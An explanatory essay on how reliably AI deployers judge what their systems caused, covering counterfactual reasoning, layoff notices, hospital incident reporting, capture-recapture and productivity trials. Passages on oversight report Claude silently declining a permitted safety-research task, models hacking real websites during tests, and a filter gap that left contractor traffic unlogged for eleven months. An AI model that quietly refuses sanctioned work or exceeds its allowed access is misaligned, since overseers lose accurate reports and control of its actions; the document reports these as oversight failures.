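# How Reliable Are Deployers' Own Judgments of What Their AI Systems Caused?

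## What deployers are asked to judge, and what would make the judgment correct

Governments, survey firms and accident investigators now ask organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) whether it saved time, led to a round of layoffs or caused an accident. The answers go into official notices, statistics and safety investigations, and other people plan around them. Answering any of these questions correctly requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI, which nobody at the organisation has seen.

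*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes three US states that have written AI into their WARN rules, which require employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. New York changed its rules in 2025 so that businesses must disclose whether a layoff relates to AI. Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026, and California's follows in July 2027. In the year after New York's change, no notice cited AI. Giella writes that either AI was not driving layoffs there or employers were not reporting the reason accurately. Nationally, the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts in 2026, through the end of November, for which AI was the stated reason, or 21% of all the cuts it counted. New York's legal notices and the national tally measure different things, but it would be surprising if none of the layoffs reported in New York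 were related to AI.

### Who gives the answer

A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A *provider* is an organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. If a hospital buys a scheduling assistant from a software company, the hospital is the deployer and the software company is the provider.

One company can be both provider and deployer. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act makes this fairly explicit, because a provider may develop a system and put it "into service", which includes supply "for own use". So a company that builds a system and runs it only in its own offices is a provider, and it is also a deployer because it uses the system. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change either definition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly reads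 two American bills from 2024, which define a deployer as an entity that operates AI for itself or for others.

The overlap matters most at the companies that build the leading models. Their staff may use those models in personnel, legal or research departments, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes, sometimes for months before public release and sometimes without one. These companies know more about the system than any customer could, but they are also judging their own product. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider capabilities than the versions sold, so a company's finding about what its model did in-house may not apply to the version its customers have.

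A *self-report* is any statement by an organisation or its staff about its own systems, such as a survey answer or a remark to a journalist. An *attestation*, such as a WARN notice, is a self-report made formally to a regulator, auditor or evaluator who may rely on it. A false attestation can carry penalties, but the person who signs one doesn't necessarily know more than the person who fills in a survey.

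### The outcome that nobody observes

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the AI system had not been used. Let Y be the outcome of interest, such as the minutes it takes to write a report. Y(1) is the value of Y if the writer uses the system, and Y(0) is its value if the same writer writes the same report without it. The effect of the system on that report is Y(1) − Y(0). If the report took 40 minutes with the system and would have taken 55 without it, the effect is −15, so the system saved 15 minutes.

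Once the writer has used the system, we can time Y(1), but we can no longer observe Y(0), the 55. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both values for the same case, so nobody can observe the effect.

People make causal judgments constantly, and many of them are right. Holland uses the example of a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the lamp come on feels sure of the outcome both with and without the flick, because the room was dark a second ago and nothing else has changed. That confidence rests on the assumption that the lamp would have stayed off if left alone. If the light had been flickering all evening, its coming on after the flick would be much weaker evidence. A deployer who compares this year's output with last year's makes the same kind of assumption, that without the AI, this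 year would have looked like last year. The assumption is usually safe for a lamp, but much less so for a business that has also hired people, lost a client and changed its software.

Deployers also have to choose what "without the system" means. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the problem with a patient who developed diabetes after three years on a high dose of a cholesterol drug. She could be compared with a patient who took no drug, a lower dose, or the same dose for two years, and the answer to whether the drug caused her diabetes can depend on which comparison is used.

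The same difficulty arose with AI in January 2026, when a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which also develops the driving system, hit a child near a school. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its computer model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure is an estimate of Y(0) from the deployer's own model. If it's right, the system made the impact milder and did not cause the contact, since the human would have hit the child too. But the federal road safety regulator planned to ask whether the car had shown appropriate caution for a school zone. Even if Waymo's figure is accurate, it doesn't answer that question, which suggests a comparison with a driver who was already going more slowly when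 the child appeared and might have stopped in time.

### Average effects and single incidents

The *average effect* of a system is the mean difference in an outcome between using it and not using it, over many cases. This is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is the outcome with the system and Y(0) is the outcome without it. *Incident attribution* is the judgment that an AI system did or did not cause one particular event. For an accident, Y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The judgment that the system caused the accident is correct when Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, meaning that the accident happened with the system and would not have happened without it. Courts call this the "but for" test.

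A system can reduce accidents overall and still cause some. Suppose a delivery company's vans make 10,000 trips with an AI driving aid and have 60 accidents. Without the aid, the same trips would have had 100. The average effect is (60 − 100) / 10,000, or four fewer accidents per thousand trips. Column A of the table shows one way the trips might divide up if someone could see the outcome of every trip both with and without the aid.

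| What would happen on the trip | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident with or without the aid | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Accident only with the aid | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Accident only without the aid | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No accident either way | 9,880 | 9,900 | 9,840 |
| **Total accidents with the aid** | **60** | **60** | **60** |
| **Total accidents without the aid** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

In column A the aid prevented 60 accidents and caused 20. The company is right that the aid makes its vans safer, and anyone hurt in one of those 20 accidents is also right that the aid caused the injury. Columns B and C have the same totals, but of the 60 accidents that happened with the aid, it caused none in B and all in C. Even perfect accident counts cannot show which column is real. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) makes the general point that even the best possible evidence about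 a treatment's effects is usually not enough to determine the probability that it caused a given outcome.

Courts have faced this gap in medicine. Dawid and Musio recount a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in their own cases. The court would consider the general claim only for the highest dose. In the two test cases, it found that the women had not established the individual claim, and Pfizer won.

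The two kinds of judgment also have different uses. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes that attribution helps to explain a past event, while estimates of effects are most useful for deciding what to do next. A company deciding whether to keep the driving aid needs the average effect. An investigator looking at one van crash needs to know whether the aid caused it, which the company's excellent safety record can't establish.

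### What a randomized trial supplies

Nobody can observe Y(0) for a case that used the system, so the next best thing is to observe it in similar cases that didn't. Finding similar cases is the hard part. If an office lets staff choose whether to use an AI writing tool, those who use it might take 50 minutes per report and those who don't might take 70. The 20-minute difference overstates the tool's effect if the people who chose it were already quicker writers. If they would have needed 55 minutes without it, the tool saved them 5 minutes, and the other 15 come from the difference in speed between the two groups.

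Statisticians call this confounding. Dawid and Musio give the example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients. That treatment will have worse results even if the two treatments are equally good.

A *randomized trial* deals with the problem by assigning the system at random. If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, quick writers are as likely to land in one group as in the other, and so are people with easy reports or a good night's sleep. This is true even of traits nobody has measured or thought of. In a large enough trial, the two groups would have performed about equally without the tool, so the average outcome in the group that doesn't get it estimates the average Y(0) for the group that does.

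A deployer's ordinary experience has no such group. More experience does not make up for this, because ten thousand reports written with the tool are all observations of Y(1). The staff may become very good at judging how long a report takes with the tool, but their estimate of how long it would take without it comes from memory, or from colleagues who differ from them in ways nobody has recorded.

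Trials measure average effects, and Holland warns that if effects vary a lot from case to case, the average may be irrelevant to the one case that someone cares about. Trials work best for measuring time savings. They are harder to use for layoffs, because a company usually makes that decision once and for the whole firm. For a single accident, a trial can estimate how much the system raises or lowers the risk in general, which is useful background but not enough to establish whether the system caused that accident.

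### Where a judgment can go wrong

A deployer's first step in judging what its AI system caused is to notice the event and the system's part in it. This is often hard. If a clerk spots a wrong figure in an AI-written letter, corrects it and moves on, the organisation has no incident to explain. Extra time can also go unnoticed when one person drafts a document faster and another spends longer checking it.

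The deployer then has to estimate the counterfactual, with all the difficulties described above. The estimate may come from a computer model, as at Waymo, or from a manager's hunch.

The deployer must then answer the question as worded, and small changes in wording can reverse the correct answer. For example, the wording of California's layoff law, Senate Bill 951, changed repeatedly. An early version, which the law firm Ogletree summarised, covered job losses "caused in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation if they affected at least 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. By June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), the bill covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers "caused in whole" by such technology. The final text, which CalMatters summarises, applies to mass layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part". The governor signed it on 30 September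 2026, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported.

Suppose an insurer lays off 100 clerks in one month and knows for certain that 60 would have lost their jobs anyway because sales fell, while the other 40 lost theirs because software took over the work. On a plain reading, the early version required an AI notice, because automation eliminated more than 25 jobs. The June version did not, because 40 is fewer than 50. The final law probably does, if 40% counts as a substantial part. The facts and the counterfactual are the same under all three wordings, so a regulator who compared answers given under different wordings would see changes that had nothing to do with AI. New York has a vaguer version of this problem. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear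 guidance on what counts.

Last, the deployer chooses which conclusions and supporting evidence to disclose. Waymo contacted the regulator on the day of the collision and made its speed figures public. But The Robot Report, a trade publication, pointed out that Waymo's claim about the human driver was difficult to verify because the company had not released a video.

### Error and concealment

A false statement can start at any of these steps, and the results look much the same from outside. The New York employers never cited AI in their notices. If some of their layoffs did stem from AI, some employers may never have traced the cuts back to a piece of software. Others may have believed the cuts would have happened anyway, or read "related to AI" too narrowly to include their own case. Still others may have known the answer and left it off the form, which is the only one of these errors that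 involves concealment.

Honest mistakes and deliberate withholding need different remedies. Better records, comparison groups and clearer forms help a deployer who is honestly mistaken, but they do little about one who knows the answer and would rather not give it. For that, a regulator needs inspections, penalties and protection for staff who speak up. The wrong remedy can also do damage. If honest mistakes bring heavy fines, a company's safest course is to investigate less, because it can't knowingly misreport what it never found out.

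In principle, an inspector can tell an honest mistake from a dishonest one by comparing what a company told the regulator with what its own files say. The mistake was probably honest if the files contain it too, but not if they contain the right answer. This comparison won't expose a company that suspects its software was responsible and decides not to investigate, because its files will match its statement. To cover that case, a rule would have to require companies to investigate as well as forbid false statements.

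## How incidents and effects come to a deployer's notice

A deployer may learn of a harm from its logs, its staff, complaints, outside researchers or the press. Each source detects some harms well and others poorly, and all of them can miss a harm that looks like normal operation.

### What each channel picks up

Logs are cheap and cover everything the software does, but they mostly flag failures that the designers foresaw. A crash shows up at once, but if a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, the log will list a completed request like any other.

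Staff can spot errors that would not appear in any log, and they can explain how those errors happened. They tend to miss harms that emerge after the customer has left, and problems so common that they have become part of the job. Extra checking time also goes unreported because the delay in each case is too short to prompt an incident report, even though two minutes on each of 10,000 cases adds up to more than 300 hours.

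Complaints come only from affected people who know that something went wrong and think it worth reporting. A few complaints can also be hard to distinguish from the usual ones. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some users of its Claude models reported worse answers in early August 2025. The company couldn't distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It then found three separate bugs.

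Outside researchers can test a system methodically, but usually only the version sold to the public, so they miss most of what a company does with AI internally. The press is good at finding dramatic events, such as a driverless taxi hitting a child, but it rarely reports small errors repeated many times, such as slightly wrong figures in a thousand letters.

Suppose a city uses AI to screen applications for housing support, and the system wrongly refuses one eligible applicant in fifty. The log shows each wrong refusal only as a processed application, and staff see only the applications that pass. A wrongly refused applicant gets a letter and assumes the rules exclude her, so she doesn't complain. Researchers can't submit fake applications, and no single refusal would interest a journalist. To find these errors, the city would need people to decide a sample of refused applications again.

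Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a refusal by Claude that Anthropic did not notice for three days. As part of its safety research, Anthropic had asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones. Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed the research notebook by hand. Mowshowitz thinks Claude may have had good reason to refuse, but agrees that refusing without saying so is a concern.

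### What US hospitals missed

The best measurements of unnoticed harm come from US hospitals and cover medical care in general, not AI. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice compared the harm visible in patients' records with the harm that hospitals' own systems had captured.

For the first study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the office randomly sampled 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. An initial screening found 420 cases with possible signs of harm, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read those records and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

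The office described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it. All 189 hospitals that replied had a system designed to capture this kind of event. Of the 293 events they answered for, their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

Staff were not much more likely to report severe harm. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death, and the unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners. The kind of event seems to have mattered more than its severity. Staff reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections.

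The 14% figure could be too low or too high. Hospitals answered about two years after the events and may have lost some reports or declined to release them, which would make the true capture rate higher. But the physicians could only find harm that left a trace in the records. If staff also failed to report the harms that left no trace, the true rate is lower.

The office repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

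| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |

HHS OIG compares the 86% with the 49% and suggests that hospitals have improved. The fairer comparison is between 14% and 35%, because the earlier study had no "unclear" category. Even that comparison may overstate the improvement, because the 2025 study counted events from more channels. The earlier study counted only events in incident reporting systems, although many hospitals already reviewed medical records at the time. The 2025 study also counted events in "other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that record reviews had flagged 54% of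 the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%.

### Why staff did not report

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators gave a reason for nearly every miss. They thought staff hadn't seen 62% of all the events as reportable, most often because there was no perceptible error or because the harm was an expected side effect (12% each). Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually report, and the administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report. These are managers' guesses about other people's decisions, so I trust the exact percentages less than the capture rate.

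The reasons in the 2025 study were similar. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* says hospital staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, because they saw them as "part of the normal course of patient care". Staff could not tell another 20% apart from the patient's underlying disease, and for 16% it was not standard practice to record such events. Only 8% were events that staff said their systems should have captured.

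Many of these reasons are already judgments about cause. A nurse who puts a patient's bleeding down to the disease has decided that it would have happened without the treatment. If she is wrong, an investigator is unlikely to see the case, because she had no reason to report it. Similarly, when a patient deteriorates after an AI model has failed to flag the risk, staff may put it down to the illness and not report it, because sick patients often get worse in hospital.

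Hospitals often did not report even the events they had captured to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal programmes or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that hospitals had reported 5. One hospital left out an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Other omissions may have been deliberate. Submitted reports can also misstate the outcome, for instance by listing a death as an injury.

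The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the amount of harm. A hospital that gets better at noticing incidents will report more of them and so look more dangerous. The Patient Safety Authority (2026), which collects incident reports from Pennsylvania health facilities, received 326,672 for 2025. Total reports rose that year while reports of high harm fell, and the Authority warns that such changes may come from differences in reporting.

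### Whether hospitals test their AI models

A hospital can check for failures in a predictive model, without waiting for someone to notice them, by comparing the model's past predictions with what happened to its own patients. Researchers call this local evaluation. It can reveal patients the model should have flagged but didn't, although establishing whether a missed warning changed what happened to them takes further work.

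Many hospitals don't evaluate their predictive models locally. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning whether the models work worse for some groups of patients. Most of them (79%) had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Hospitals that relied on a supplier probably knew less about how their models worked, and they were less likely to have evaluated them than hospitals that built their own.

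Testing has become more common since then. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, the share of hospitals using such models that evaluated all or most of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that evaluated all or most of them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored their models after putting them into use.

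These figures are self-reported. The 2023 data come from an American Hospital Association survey, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. In the 2024 survey, hospitals reported what proportion of their models had been through each kind of evaluation, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. A hospital that ran a careful study and one that looked briefly at a month of results could give the same answer.

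Responsibility for testing is also sometimes unclear. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, reports that three-quarters of hospitals held several entities accountable for evaluating predictive AI. That may bring in more expertise, but it also makes it easier for each entity to assume that another has done the work.

Generative AI, which writes text such as draft notes and letters, is harder to check this way. A hospital can compare a risk score with what happened to the patient, but a draft letter has no later outcome that shows whether it was right. By 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 66% used predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

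### The gap that Anthropic missed for eleven months

Anthropic has much more technical expertise than a typical hospital, yet it failed to notice a large gap in its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

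The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the affected traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". For eleven months, these platforms would have raised no alarms whether or not contractors asked dangerous questions.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had a model screen every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from exercises in which people try to make an AI model misbehave. Staff read those 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on the screening model's accuracy, because staff did not read the conversations it did not flag.

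Anthropic's earlier risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic learned of two other problems after prompts from outside. In April 2026, a tip led it to confirm that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Mowshowitz notes that the company noticed three cases in which its models hacked real websites during tests only when it carried out a large review, prompted by events at OpenAI. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and "who, if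 anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

None of this shows that Anthropic is worse than its competitors at noticing problems. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

A deployer with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake.

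Suppose a company's log holds 40 incidents, outside complaints describe 30, and 10 appear in both. The log contains 10 of the 30 incidents that people complained about, or one third. If it also caught a third of all the incidents, then its 40 entries are a third of the total, which must be about 120. In symbols, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both:

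N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

The two lists together contain 60 different incidents (40 + 30 − 10), so about 60 of the estimated 120 are on neither. The estimate is rough when the overlap is this small. With 7 matches the estimated total would be 171, and with 13 it would be 92. The company also has to recognise when a log entry and a complaint describe the same incident, and every match it misses raises the estimate.

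The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that incidents that drew a complaint were as likely to be logged as those that didn't. This is often false, because obvious failures tend to end up on both lists and subtle ones on neither. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimated total too low and the log look more complete than it is. If there were another 80 wrongful refusals that nobody logged or complained about, the true total would be 200 and the log would have caught a fifth of them, but the formula would still give 120.

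Copying entries between lists has the same effect. If staff add 10 of the unlogged complaints to the log, the log grows to 50 and the overlap to 20. The estimate falls to 50 × 30 / 20 = 75, although the number of incidents hasn't changed.

The estimate can also be too high. If staff phone the customer whenever the log shows a problem, fewer of those customers will complain, so fewer incidents will appear in both the log and the complaints. I expect underestimation to be the larger error for most deployers, because the harms that are hardest to see tend to be missing from every list.

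Checking a random sample of ordinary cases avoids much of this, because the sample doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If the company in the example had handled 10,000 cases, it could pick 500 at random and have people examine them closely. Finding 10 incidents would suggest a rate of 2%, or about 200 in all, including the quiet refusals.

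## How well people estimate what would have happened without the system

After noticing a change, such as faster reports or more errors, a deployer has to estimate what would have happened without the AI. Researchers can't check that estimate for a single case, but they can check many together by running a randomized trial and asking participants what difference they think the system made. They can then compare the *perceived gain*, the improvement people say a system brought, with the *measured gain*, the improvement shown by timing, output or accounts.

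Few studies compare people's estimates with the results of a field experiment on the same people. In 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, knew of only one such study of AI and productivity, which was its own.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models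 available at the time. They could also choose not to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took about two hours each. METR defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. METR estimated S with a regression that adjusts for how hard the developers had expected each task to be, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

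Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown could therefore have been very small. But the whole interval is far from a 20% saving, so we can be much more confident that the developers misjudged AI's effect than about the size of the slowdown.

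Experts did no better. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and the machine learning specialists predicted 38% less.

The developers were mainly wrong about how long their tasks would have taken without AI. METR measured time using the developers' own reports of how long they had spent on each task. A developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI and thinks AI cut her time by 20% must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand (119 ÷ 0.8). Going by the trial's average, it would have taken 100, so she is right about the time she spent but overestimates the time without AI by 49 minutes.

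Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work by hand.

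The slowdown applies to a narrow group of people who knew their code extremely well and worked on large, complicated projects, where the AI tended to do worse. Earlier trials that used artificial coding exercises found speedups of 21% and 56%. METR warned against reading its result as a general verdict on AI coding tools, and the tools have since changed a great deal. Even so, skilled people who used a tool for months, on work they knew well, misjudged whether it sped them up or slowed them down.

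### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using AI agents, which carry out a whole coding task with little supervision. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time.

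METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its experiment missed much of the gain. A growing number of developers had refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

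Holding tasks back from a trial can hide a large effect even if the remaining tasks are properly randomized. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would save 10 minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four, so the average saving is 30 minutes. If the developer holds back the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of 10 minutes, which is correct for the six tasks it includes but too low for the developer's work as a whole.

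Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip required them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to give up on the hardest work, the tasks they complete without AI will be easier than the ones they complete with it, and AI will look less useful than it is.

When people refuse to work without AI, there is nobody to compare the AI users with, and this problem is worst for the people and tasks that AI may help most. Agents also make it harder to time work done with AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken.

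METR's case for a larger hidden gain rests partly on interviews and surveys, which the first trial gives good reason to treat with caution. Some evidence suggests that developers can tell where AI will help. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD reanalysed METR's data and estimated a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is weak evidence, because TFD gave no margin of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference. TFD's estimate rose to about 20% under the assumption that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped these much more. The real figure could be higher or lower, since nobody has data on the missing tasks.

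### Faster work and more valuable work

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

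These answers don't necessarily conflict. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and, before AI, spent all of them on her main project. With AI, she does the same work in 25 hours and uses the other 15 to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Everything she produced would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is right to say she works 3 times as fast. But without AI, she would never have spent 80 hours on charts and dashboards. If they are worth 40% as much as her main project, her work is worth 1.4 times as much as before.

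The speed question compares her week with one in which she did all the same tasks by hand, while the value question compares it with the week she would actually have had without AI. Only the second comparison measures what her employer gained. Similarly, the research group Epoch AI warns that its own estimates of how long AI-assisted code would have taken to write unaided are an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else.

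The value figures may also be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. Some of the resulting work was public for two of them, and METR was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the early-2025 trial, they may have overcorrected for it, or their work may have been different. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

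The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR also wrote two of its value questions so that they should get roughly the same answer, but the answers differed noticeably. This suggests that many respondents were not basing their answers on a firm belief about their own productivity. This is a concern because some AI companies use staff surveys when judging how much AI is speeding up their own research.

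### Copilot in the British government

The UK government ran a much larger test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can draft documents, summarise meetings and answer questions about files. The government gave licences to 20,000 employees in the last three months of 2024. These employees saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

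The figure of 26 minutes a day comes from a survey with 7,115 responses. Staff picked a range for their daily saving, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts used the midpoint of each range except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. The calculation included no group without Copilot. The report advises readers to consider other research on the value of self-reported savings, although its summary states the 26 minutes as fact.

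The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the same experiment, studied its own staff more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It had 300 employees keep diaries for a week. For each of 1,424 uses of Copilot, they recorded how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would normally have done the task at all.

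The evaluators then adjusted the savings. If someone spent 20 minutes on a task and threw the result away, the evaluators counted those 20 minutes as lost. They also counted as lost any time spent on extra tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. The table gives the average hours saved per task for some uses.

| Task | As staff reported it | Unused results counted as lost time | Extra tasks also counted as lost time |
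|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The saving on drafting hardly changes, but most of the apparent saving on editing disappears, and images go from a large gain to a loss. The last column probably understates the benefit, because it treats every extra task as worthless. If someone uses Copilot to make a useful extra chart in half an hour that would have taken two hours by hand, the first column records a gain of an hour and a half and the last column records a loss of half an hour. The right figure depends on what the chart was worth, which the diaries didn't measure.

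After full adjustment, the diaries and the big survey give similar estimates of the time saved. Weighted by how often staff recorded each task, the adjusted savings average a little under half an hour per task. The diary keepers recorded just under five tasks each in the week, so they saved about 25 minutes per working day. Without the adjustments, the same calculation gives nearly an hour. The match with the survey's 26 minutes is not independent confirmation, because both figures depend on staff guessing how long their work would have taken without Copilot.

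The department tested those guesses by timing six people doing set tasks with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users took about 13 minutes to summarise reports, compared with 42 minutes for the others, and their summaries were better. They were only seconds faster at writing emails. They took 25 minutes to analyse data in Excel, compared with less than 21 minutes for the others, and were less accurate, even though the diaries showed a time saving for data analysis. Differences in skill could explain any of these results, because the groups were so small and people weren't randomly assigned to them. But the Excel result is a good reason to be cautious about the diary figure for data analysis.

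The department found no robust evidence that the time savings made staff more productive. But it said it had collected little data on the question, so the finding doesn't show that productivity stayed the same. Some staff used the time for work they thought more important, and others took a walk at lunchtime.

In a third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a proper comparison group of 2,535 employees without it. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reported that the evaluation found a saving of 19 minutes a day. This design is stronger because analysts can compare users with people who worked without Copilot, although both groups were still reporting on themselves.

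### Prizes and job training

People made similar errors before generative AI. For *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (2018), McKenzie surveyed entrants to Nigeria's YouWiN! business plan competition, in which winners received an average of $50,000. McKenzie asked winners what would have happened if they had lost, and losers what would have happened if they had won. Each person estimated their chance of running a business, their number of employees and their monthly sales. Because the competition was also an experiment, McKenzie could compare these beliefs with the measured effect of winning.

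The winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their businesses survive and grow. They knew how their businesses were doing, so they must have been too pessimistic about how they would have done without the money. The losers greatly overestimated how much larger their businesses would have become if they had won.

The losers did estimate fairly well how much winning would have raised their chances of running a business at all. McKenzie cautions that this may be because the effect was close to its upper limit. If nearly every winner is running a business, a loser who says "I would certainly be running one" will be about right, even without understanding what the money does.

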